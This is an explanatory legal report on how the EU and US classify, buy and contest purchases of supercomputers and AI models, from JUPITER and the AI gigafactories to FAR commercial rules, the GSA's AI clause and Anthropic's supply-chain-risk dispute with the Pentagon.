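JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, was the first European supercomputer to perform a billion billion calculations per second. In October 2023 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking signed a €273 million contract with Eviden, a French company in the Atos group, and ParTec, a German supercomputing firm, to deliver, install and maintain the machine. The project's total budget, including several years of operation, was about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state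 of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. EuroHPC owns JUPITER, and the Jülich centre houses and runs it.

The EU's own bodies buy under its Financial Regulation rather than Directive 2014/24/EU, but the categories are the same. Installing a computer is incidental to supplying it. Maintenance is a service, but the hardware surely made up most of the price, so the contract was for supplies. The Common Procurement Vocabulary also lists supercomputers as supplies, with their own code.

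The classification depended on what EuroHPC left out of the contract. Jülich's staff run the machine, and the centre buys the electricity. If one supplier had provided and operated the system for the full €500 million, the services would have been worth at least €227 million before counting maintenance. The hardware might then have made up less than half of the price, and the same machine could have been bought under a service contract. For a purchase of this size, that classification would have changed very little.

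Who the buyer was mattered more to losing bidders than how the purchase was classified. The Remedies Directives bind member states, so they do not apply to a purchase by an EU body. A firm that wanted to contest the JUPITER award would have had to sue in the EU's General Court. The Financial Regulation also provides for a standstill, but suing does not automatically suspend the award, so the firm would have had to persuade the court's president to suspend it. Bidders for EuroHPC contracts therefore have weaker protection than bidders for a German ministry's contract to buy a smaller machine.

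### What the EU is buying from the gigafactories

EuroHPC already supports a network of 19 "AI factories", centres that give companies and researchers access to its supercomputers for AI work. The gigafactories are to be much larger, and private investors are to pay for most of them. The Council of the EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation in early 2026 to include them, and on 30 July the European Commission opened a call for up to seven.

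The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion in EU and national funding, which the Commission expects to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The call has two lots, each with two phases, and was open to consortia of firms, public bodies and investors, or to project companies they had created for the purpose. An earlier, informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

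| | Lot one | Lot two |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per project, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Advanced AI processors, phase one | At least as many as in Europe's most powerful AI factory | Up to twice as many |
| Advanced AI processors, phase two | At least three times as many | At least four times as many |

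If the benchmark is JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, a lot-one gigafactory would grow to at least 72,000 processors and a lot-two gigafactory to at least 96,000.

If seven projects each received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion in total. StartupCafe's *7 gigafabrici de inteligență artificială (AI) vor fi înființate în Europa* reports that participating states are to match the EU's contribution, which accounts for the full €10 billion. The public share would then be a third of a €30 billion programme. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed, which is what the EU would pay if all seven projects received the maximum for phase one. Phase two will probably depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

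EuroHPC and 18 member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, will jointly buy computing time from the projects they select, a purchase that the EU classifies as a service. Each project's consortium finances, builds and owns the data centre, sells the remaining time to other customers and bears the loss if it goes unsold. The authorities are better described as large early customers than as grantors of a concession, even though the operator depends on the market for two-thirds of its money. A concession is a right that a public body grants, and companies need no such right to build a data centre and sell time on it.

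The arrangement is also closer to build-own-operate than to build-operate-transfer, because the public side pays for computing time, not for a facility it will later take over. EuroHPC can decide in a few years what to do with JUPITER, but a gigafactory's owners will decide when to replace its chips and whom else to serve. Public buyers can influence those decisions only through their contracts or any shares they hold.

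Like a BOT partner, the private owners can choose their suppliers without a public tender. EU procurement law covers subsidised private building projects only for certain kinds of construction, and only when the subsidy exceeds half the cost, so a one-third share is too small. The project company would have to follow the directive if it were a "body governed by public law". To be one, it must have legal personality, and its founders must have set it up to meet a general need that is not industrial or commercial. The state must also provide most of its money, supervise its management or appoint most of its board. A gigafactory that sells computing time at market prices and bears its own losses should fail the general-need condition, even if a state owns most of its shares. One that served universities at cost, with a government covering its deficits, might well meet all three conditions.

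The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the consortia can get hardware. Stan points out that the chips will remain American, which is awkward for a project meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. According to ITPro, the Commission replies that large and predictable demand will encourage European firms to design AI processors and, in time, to make them. But European chips are unlikely to fill the first gigafactories, because construction is due to start in 2027.

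The call was due to close on 12 November 2026, with decisions by early 2027. Each consortium must open its gigafactory within 18 months of signing its contract, so one that signs in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028. EuroHPC is managing the evaluation, and a losing consortium would probably have to challenge the decision in the General Court, which would not automatically suspend it.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

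On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directives on public contracts, utilities and concessions with a single regulation. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* explains that a regulation would apply directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it.

According to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime*, the proposal still separates works, supplies, services and concessions. It also keeps the thresholds at roughly their present level, with €5,404,000 for works and concessions and €140,000 for central government supplies and services. The €4 million server order would therefore still need an EU-wide tender, unlike the €4 million conversion. Concessions would lose their separate law but keep some special rules.

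Procedures would change more. In *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, the European Commission announces three procedures in place of five and expects the reform to save buyers and firms €650 million a year. Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026) describes an open procedure, in which any firm could bid, and two others. In the dynamic procedure, meant for recurring purchases, firms would join a pool and then compete for individual contracts, which might suit rented computing time. In the innovation procedure, a buyer would describe a problem, test the solutions firms offered and buy the successful one. A ministry that wants an AI system but cannot specify it in advance could use this procedure.

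Buyers would normally have to give quality at least 30 percent of the score in every category, or 50 percent in labour-intensive contracts, unless they justified a departure. A buyer ordering servers could still give price 70 percent.

The proposal would also remove research and development services from procurement law entirely and leave them to a separate European Innovation Act. How custom AI training is classified would then matter more than it does now. Many contracts would combine work that looks like an ordinary service, such as fitting an existing model to a ministry's documents, with work that looks like research, such as developing a new training method.

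The proposed regulation would give public buyers clearer powers to favour European bidders and products where the EU's trade commitments allow it. An earlier draft of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, leaked before the proposal appeared, would have let the Commission itself close particular procedures to bidders not covered by those commitments when the EU's strategic interests required it. The regulation would not by itself end the standstill or the automatic suspension, because the Remedies Directives are not among the three laws it would replace.

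Greenberg Traurig's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that Germany's state governments support simpler rules but, in resolutions of October 2026, criticised the move from directives to a regulation, which would leave them less room to adapt the rules. In late November, Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) noted that the Parliament's committee had not yet named the member who will lead on the proposal and that the Council's working party was only starting its discussions. The institutions hope to finish by the end of 2027.

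### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's other proposal, of 3 June 2026, would grade cloud services by how free they are of foreign control, a classification unrelated to the one into works, supplies and services. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describes four levels. Level 1 requires data processing and storage on infrastructure in the EU. Level 2 adds evidence of independence from other countries and transparency about the software's origins. Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, though the Commission may recognise foreign providers, and level 4 allows no foreign interference. The Commission estimates that only 1 percent of public services need level 4.

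An American developer that sells access to its model from a European data centre could probably meet level 1. The higher levels would be harder, because the US CLOUD Act can compel American companies to hand over data they host abroad. The proposal would also have public bodies encourage the use of open-source components, while letting them consider cost, security and how well the product works. That would favour models whose weights anyone can download, but would not rule out closed ones.

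Under this proposal, the line between supplies and services could start to matter for large purchases too, because the rules are for cloud services. A ministry that rented AI chips would have to work out which level it needed, but one that bought the same chips, from the same American company, and installed them in its own building would be buying supplies and probably wouldn't have to.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has drawn objections from opposite directions. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology firms. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers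 as a problem of information security.

The scoring rules fit Irion's view better. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* reports that only 15 of the 120 points in a tender exist purely to favour European suppliers. A foreign firm that received none of them would still win if it led by more than 15 points on the other 105, most of which go to technical performance and cost. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, could often do that. At levels 3 and 4, however, a provider that fails the ownership conditions cannot make up for it with a better price, so the trade group's complaint is stronger there.

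The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the Act, and supporters hope for adoption in late 2027. EuroHPC plans to sign the gigafactory contracts that year, so it will probably buy the first computing time before either new law applies.

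## How the United States buys frontier models

In the United States, federal agencies can buy AI systems and computing power under lighter rules, and largely on the seller's usual terms, if the seller offers the same thing to private customers. This matters more than whether the purchase is classed as a good or a service. In the European Union, too, it makes little difference for most large purchases whether a ministry buys AI servers or rents time on them.

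### Supplies, services and two labels that cut across them

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which they supplement with their own rules. The FAR has separate provisions for supplies, services, construction, and research and development. Supplies include all property except land, so a server is a supply. Leases of government land for AI data centres follow other laws. Computing time is a service, and training a new kind of model could be research and development. The category determines, for example, which minimum-wage law protects the workers.

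The term "information technology" covers computers, software and related services. An agency's chief information officer normally has to approve such purchases, and cloud services need a security authorisation from the government-wide programme FedRAMP. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, must also weigh supply-chain risk when it buys information technology for national security systems. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* applies this duty to technology acquired "whether as a service or as a supply".

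The other label is "commercial product or service". According to the Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a commercial item is of a type that private organisations or the public customarily use for non-governmental purposes. Its maker must also have sold, leased or licensed it to the public, or offered to do so. Congress has since split "commercial items" into products and services. An item stays commercial if the seller makes changes that customers can ordinarily buy, or minor changes for the government. A chatbot subscription easily meets this definition. A model that a developer fine-tunes on an agency's documents probably does too, because developers offer fine-tuning to companies.

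A model that a developer trains from scratch for military use looks much less commercial, but Pentagon contracting officers may treat anything they buy from a "nontraditional defense contractor" as commercial. This is, roughly, a firm that has done no defence work under the full federal cost-accounting rules in the past year. Its services count as commercial if it uses the same staff and similar pricing methods for its private customers. Custom training can therefore be a commercial service in the United States, although most of the systems described so far would class it as consulting.

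The Buy American Act normally makes agencies favour domestic supplies, but since 2004 Congress has exempted products classed as both commercial and information technology. An agency that needs a few foreign-made AI servers therefore does not have to pay extra for American ones.

### What commercial status brings

In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress told agencies to buy commercial items whenever practicable. Officials can use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to about $9 million and shorter notice periods for many larger ones.

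The government also asks less about the seller's costs when it buys a commercial product. On a large custom contract without real competition, a firm may have to certify its cost data and open its accounts to auditors. For a commercial product, officials compare the price with what other customers pay. If an agency orders 10,000 subscriptions at 300 dollars each, it can check the 3 million dollar total against the developer's price list without learning what the model cost to train. When market research isn't enough to judge the price, Pentagon contracting officers look at recent sales and then at other information, which can include uncertified cost data. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026) summarises a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum that calls for fewer government-specific audits and for decisions on commercial status within 15 business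 days.

The licence may matter most for AI. Agencies accept the licence a seller customarily gives the public if it complies with federal law and meets their needs. An agency cannot, for example, agree to cover the seller's legal losses without limit, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The rest of the developer's usual terms, including any rules on how customers may use the model, apply unless the two sides negotiate something else.

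These rules are being rewritten under an order President Trump gave in April 2025. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) calls the rewrite the most comprehensive in over 40 years. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, published model text, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which authorise departures from the official rules for a whole class of contracts. The Pentagon has used the new commercial chapter since 1 February 2026. Formal rulemaking has lagged behind, with eight of twelve planned rulemakings under way by September, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

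The September proposals strengthen the commercial preference by rephrasing policy statements as directives. They would let an agency require documentation of changes it paid for in commercial software, but the agency would get further rights in the software only if the seller agreed. They also confirm that construction can be a commercial service, so an agency could buy the building, the chips and the model under the same chapter, although construction would also still follow its own rules.

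If any part of the Pentagon has bought a product under the commercial rules, later buyers must normally do the same. An officer who disagrees has to refer the question to the head of the contracting office, who has 30 days to confirm the earlier treatment or explain in writing why it was wrong. A frontier developer that wins one small commercial order therefore has a good chance of keeping its commercial status on much larger ones.

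### Palantir and the duty to check the market

*Palantir v. United States* shows what can happen when an agency ignores the commercial preference. In 2014 the Army began planning a second version of DCGS-A, its system for combining intelligence from many sensors, with a new data architecture. Palantir, a software company, already sold Gotham, a platform that integrates and analyses data from different sources, and parts of the government had bought it as a commercial item.

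The Army's own research supported buying at least some of the system. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended starting with commercial cloud services and a commercial data platform, then adding applications. In July 2015 Army analysts also preferred a mix of commercial software and custom development. But a market research report that month concluded that the "development effort cannot be procured as a commercial product". It named three missing features but gave no supporting analysis. It also dismissed Palantir's answers to the Army's questionnaires because the company had given no examples of relevant experience. Palantir had complained that the questionnaires asked mostly about firms' ability to run development projects.

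In December 2015 the Army invited bids to design and build the system over six years, with the government reimbursing the winner's costs. Palantir protested unsuccessfully to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, and sued on 30 June 2016. The next day the government formally found that the system was not commercial.

In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The Federal Circuit affirmed the injunction on appeal in September 2018. Under the act, an agency must use its market research to determine whether commercial products meet its needs. If none does, it must consider whether a seller could modify one, or whether the agency could reasonably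 change its own requirements. The government objected that Horn had invented stricter duties, such as a duty to "fully investigate" the market, but the appeal judges thought she had only used other words for "determine". They held that the Army did not have to write a formal record of its decision but did need enough reasoning on file for a court to review, and they found almost none.

The ruling did not require the Army to buy Gotham. An agency that seriously considers a commercial product and explains why it falls short should still be able to build its own. Schooner therefore asks, in *Commercial Products and Services*, whether the case made the market research requirement stricter or was "much ado about nothing", since the duty was an old one. The case did change the outcome for Palantir, which the Army chose in 2019 to supply the replacement. An agency that wanted to train its own language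 model today would first have to consider whether it could adapt an existing one.

Few firms can enforce that duty, though. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit heard a complaint from a computer-vision software company that an intelligence agency was developing its own version through a larger contract, for which the company had not bid. National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Reminder* (2026) explains that only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract in dispute may now protest in court. Palantir qualified because it wanted the Army's whole contract, but a start-up that makes one component of an AI system usually would not.

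### Protests, stays and injunctions

A supplier can protest to the agency, to the GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. The GAO is the cheapest independent forum. It must decide within 100 days, and although its recommendations are not binding, agencies nearly always follow them.

A timely protest to the GAO also suspends the purchase automatically. If the protest comes before the award, the agency generally may not sign a contract. After the award, the agency must suspend work if the GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award or within five days of a required debriefing, where officials explain the decision to a losing bidder. The GAO has a day to notify the agency, so a careful bidder files a day early. The American stay often interrupts a contract that has already begun, whereas the European Union's automatic suspension prevents the buyer from signing.

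The agency can override the stay if it finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances make it impossible to wait. After an award, it can also do so by finding that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. *Federal Circuit Rejects Proposed Heightened Standard for Challenging CICA Stay Overrides* (Hopkins, 2026) describes the stay as one of the most important protections a contractor has. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit made the stay harder to override with its ruling in *Life Science Logistics v. United States*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, had let the winner of a $236 million drug-storage contract start work despite a rival's protest, and the Federal Circuit agreed with the trial court that this override was arbitrary.

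The government had argued that anyone challenging a stay override should have to meet the demanding test for an injunction. According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Holds Challengers to CICA Stay Overrides Need Not Satisfy Four-Factor* (2026), the court required only proof that the override was arbitrary and capricious. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, reports that the court thought a stricter test would encourage agencies to override more stays, perhaps all of them. An agency that overrides a stay on an AI contract will need a better reason than the speed of AI progress, because that would justify an override every time.

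The Court of Federal Claims has neither an automatic stay nor a 100-day limit. To get an injunction there, a supplier must show that it has a good case, that it would suffer harm money cannot repair, and that an order would be fair to both sides and serve the public. Congress also requires the court to consider national defence and security. The contractor in the Philippine passport case failed to meet similar conditions, but American judges have more readily found them met.

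### The JEDI cloud contract

The dispute over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract shows that purchases of commercial services can still be delayed. The Pentagon planned to buy up to $10 billion of commercial cloud services from a single company over ten years. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued the following month instead of filing a protest with the GAO, which can trigger an automatic stay.

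On 13 February 2020 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith ordered the Pentagon to stop work on the contract. She thought Amazon would probably prove that officials had accepted a Microsoft price based on storage that did not meet their own requirements. Amazon had to post 42 million dollars to cover the government's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. The Pentagon evaluated the bids again and confirmed Microsoft in September 2020, but the work remained on hold. Amazon also claimed that President Trump had improperly influenced the award, and in April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss that claim. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, twenty months after awarding it, saying that it no longer met the department's needs.

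JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four companies compete for individual orders. Under the 1994 act, courts generally cannot hear protests about orders placed under an existing contract of this kind, and the GAO hears only those above a set value. A ministry that signs up several AI developers at the start and divides its spending into orders is therefore much less likely to face a legal dispute like the one over JEDI.

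### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon mostly avoided procurement contracts in its first large agreements with frontier developers. In June and July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards of up to 200 million dollars each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. At signing, the Pentagon committed only about 2 million dollars to OpenAI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction agreements" for prototypes, which are not procurement contracts. The Pentagon has since designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

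Congress created this type of agreement in 1958, when it allowed NASA to enter into contracts, leases "or other transactions". It extended the power to defence research in 1989 and to prototypes in 1994. According to the Court of Federal Claims in *Raytheon Company v. United States* (2025), the Pentagon made 496 such awards worth 2.2 billion dollars in the 2017 fiscal year and 4,391 worth 10.7 billion in 2022. Nearly two-thirds of the 2022 awards involved a later production contract or gave the Pentagon an option to sign one.

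Other transactions are exempt from the FAR, the Competition in Contracting Act and most other procurement statutes. They are also exempt from the normal rules on the government's rights in inventions it has paid for, so a developer can negotiate who owns an adapted model and how the military may use it. The Pentagon must still use competition for prototype awards "to the maximum extent practicable". Normally, either a nontraditional contractor must take a significant part in the project or the private parties must pay a third of the cost. The GAO generally has access to the records of agreements above 5 million dollars.

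| | Custom development contract | Commercial purchase | Other transaction for a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Full FAR procedures | Simpler FAR procedures | As far as practicable |
| Price | Often certified costs and audits | Market prices | Negotiated |
| Rights and permitted uses | Largely standard government clauses | Seller's customary licence, where lawful | Whatever the two sides agree |
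| Challenges by rivals | GAO or Court of Federal Claims | GAO or Court of Federal Claims | Disputed |

The Pentagon may follow a successful prototype with a production agreement, sometimes without another competition. A rival that missed the prototype stage might then have no later chance to bid, so it matters whether a court or agency will hear its complaint. McCarty (2026), in *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement*, places such disputes in a "legal gray zone" between nontraditional buying and the usual procurement oversight, and examines whether the GAO, the claims court or the federal district courts can hear them.

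The GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use an other transaction. Courts have disagreed about which of them should hear other complaints about these agreements. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims decided it could not hear SpaceX's complaint about awards to develop launch vehicles, and a district court in California took the case and rejected it. When MD Helicopters challenged the Army's helicopter prototypes, the GAO dismissed its protest for lack of jurisdiction. A district court in Arizona then ruled in 2020 that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The company never filed there, so nobody ruled on the merits of its complaint.

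In Raytheon's challenge to a missile-defence project, Judge Armando Bonilla tried to settle which disputes belong in the Court of Federal Claims. He reasoned that the SpaceX awards helped to create a market from which the Air Force might later buy. He concluded that when an agency instead wants a specific product or service for its own direct benefit, the dispute belongs in that court, even if the agency has not yet promised to buy anything.

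Judge Hertling of the same court disagreed four months later. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, he held that the court had no power over a prototype competition until the agency committed itself to buying. Prairie and Clark (2025), in *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling*, call this more restrictive than several recent decisions. Hertling acknowledged that it created "an effective jurisdictional blackout" during prototyping.

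In October 2026 Judge Philip Hadji declined to follow *Telesto*. The Navy had invited proposals for unmanned ships, and only firms chosen for the prototype stage could go on to production. It eliminated 18 of 25 bidders, and two of them, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, protested. As National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026) explains, Hadji held that procurement begins when an agency identifies a need, and that the Navy could not postpone the court's jurisdiction by delaying its promise to buy. Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026) notes that neither ruling binds the court's other judges. The Federal Circuit has not decided the issue.

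The frontier AI agreements would probably be open to protest under Hadji's approach, because the Pentagon wanted tools for its own work. Under Hertling's approach, a rival might have to wait until the prototype ended to protest. Anthropic's agreement was to last two years. By then, the developer's software could be deeply integrated into military systems, and the losing models would be obsolete.

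*Saving Other Transaction Agreements from Bid Protest Review* (2024) defends the opposite policy. It argues that protests would spoil a flexible research tool and asks Congress to define "procurement" in the statute that gives the court jurisdiction. Hadji's answer was that other transactions remain exempt from the FAR, so a judge checks only whether the agency obeyed the prototype statute and its own invitation. This is convincing where the prototype is the only route to a production contract, but an agency that funds several small experiments with no plan to buy has a stronger case for avoiding protests.

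### AI for a dollar

Civilian agencies mostly buy AI as a commercial product, often through the GSA's Schedules, which are long-term catalogue contracts with prices and terms that any agency can use. In August 2025 the GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government at the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. xAI followed in September at 42 cents for 18 months.

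At these prices, cost and competition rules have little effect. An official can normally make a purchase below 15,000 dollars without asking for rival quotes, and a price of 47 cents doesn't need an audit. The deals saved money and let staff try several models side by side, but they create a risk at renewal. If an agency gets 20,000 employees used to one chatbot and the annual price rises to 240 dollars a person, the bill would be 4.8 million dollars a year. The agency would have to consider competitors at that point, but its files, training and habits would make it easier to stay with the developer that had charged almost nothing.

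### The GSA's AI clause

In March 2026 the GSA proposed its own terms for AI sold through the Schedules. The draft came just after the government's public break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the draft would have required sellers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. It would also have banned AI components made, developed or controlled by foreign entities.

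GSA's draft AI clause went against the usual rules for commercial purchases. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) notes that schedule contracts normally include the seller's standard licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden any other AI terms, even ones the government had already accepted. An agency would still have bought the model as a commercial product, but the developer could no longer have relied on its own usage rules.

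After industry objected, the GSA published a narrower draft in June that dropped the ban on foreign components. The draft drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that critics including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Those principles come from a 2025 presidential order against ideological bias in models that agencies buy. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

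The final clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, appeared on 28 September and took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause therefore covers an agency's chatbot subscription but not a consultant's use of a chatbot in its own back office.

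Most of the clause protects data. Contractors may not train or improve models on government data unless the contract allows it, and they must keep that data separate from other customers' data. They have 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data. The government owns its data and anything a contractor develops specifically for it, while the developer keeps the underlying model. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons in steps or acts as an agent must give users a summary of the steps it records, but need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

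Other provisions cover the model's behaviour. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. They have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model's answers less truthful. The government may run its own tests for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time.

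The GSA also limited what a contractor that breaks its contract must pay towards shutting down the system to 25 percent of the order's value. Fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, are exempt from the rules on foreign control that contractors must otherwise pass on to their suppliers. Models with only published weights are not exempt, so the companies that objected in the summer got part of what they wanted. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found some earlier critics relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. They have some reason to worry, because the government's testing power is open-ended and developers cannot know in advance what it will test for.

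The clause is another class deviation. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and officials may add it to existing contracts. It will remain policy until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation after another round of public comment.

### Contract terms in place of legislation

The clause does some of what an AI law would do, but contracts are arguably a poor substitute for one. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it on their own. The GSA's terms changed substantially twice in seven months, and a later administrator could withdraw them without a vote in Congress. The public cannot normally sue to enforce them. They also do not automatically apply to the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which may govern the most sensitive uses of AI and whose terms the public may never see.

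Congress has legislated on federal use of AI only in pieces, while the GSA took less than eight months to bring a contract clause from first draft into force. Officials can revise a clause when the technology changes and enforce it quickly by suspending the model. A developer that builds better audit logs for federal customers may well offer them to everyone else.

The reply is strongest on data protection, where the agency wants much the same thing as the citizens whose records it holds. It is weak on limits to the government's own use of a model, because the agency writing the clause would be restraining itself. Under the March draft, only the law would have limited federal use, so the contract would not have filled any gaps in the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons. A developer that wants stricter limits has to negotiate them itself and may lose the customer, as Anthropic did.

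## Anthropic and the Pentagon in court

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. A judge in California set one aside in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, reasoning that a developer can "manipulate" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks.

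### The demand for all lawful uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other firms' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic made its own two-year agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to 200 million dollars. This was an "other transaction agreement" for prototypes, although National Law Review calls it a contract.

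*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

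Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. Pentagon officials answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

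On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the two designations on 3 March. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

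The justification came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Besides the disputed clause, he cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. He feared that Anthropic might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

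### The two statutes

Congress passed section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code in a defence act for 2011, out of concern that foreign suppliers could compromise military networks. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both let officials exclude a supplier because of "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
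|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Heads of the Pentagon and the military departments | Head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | "Covered systems", meaning national security systems | "Covered articles", meaning information technology and telecommunications generally |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
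| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Notice and 30 days to respond, which officials may postpone in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Neither definition mentions AI. A model comes under both statutes because it is information technology, which in federal law includes software and services as well as computers. Coverage therefore does not depend, as it does under the World Bank's rules, on whether the developer hands over the model weights or sells access over a network. An April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), describes Hegseth's finding as covering "AI goods or services" together.

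How the agency uses the model matters more under section 3252 than under section 4713. Section 3252 covers systems for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces and weapons. The Pentagon may also exclude information technology that it buys to put into such a system, if tampering with the technology could endanger the system. Claude therefore qualifies when it helps analysts on an intelligence network, but probably not when it answers questions about parking at a military base. Both uses qualify under section 4713, because its covered articles include ordinary information technology and every type of cloud service.

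Both statutes apply to "covered procurements". These are mainly purchases in which the agency has made supply-chain risk a requirement or scoring factor in the tender, or has addressed it in a contract clause. In these purchases, the agency may exclude a supplier or forbid a contractor to use that supplier as a subcontractor. Because the agency writes the tender and the clauses, it can largely decide which of its purchases are covered.

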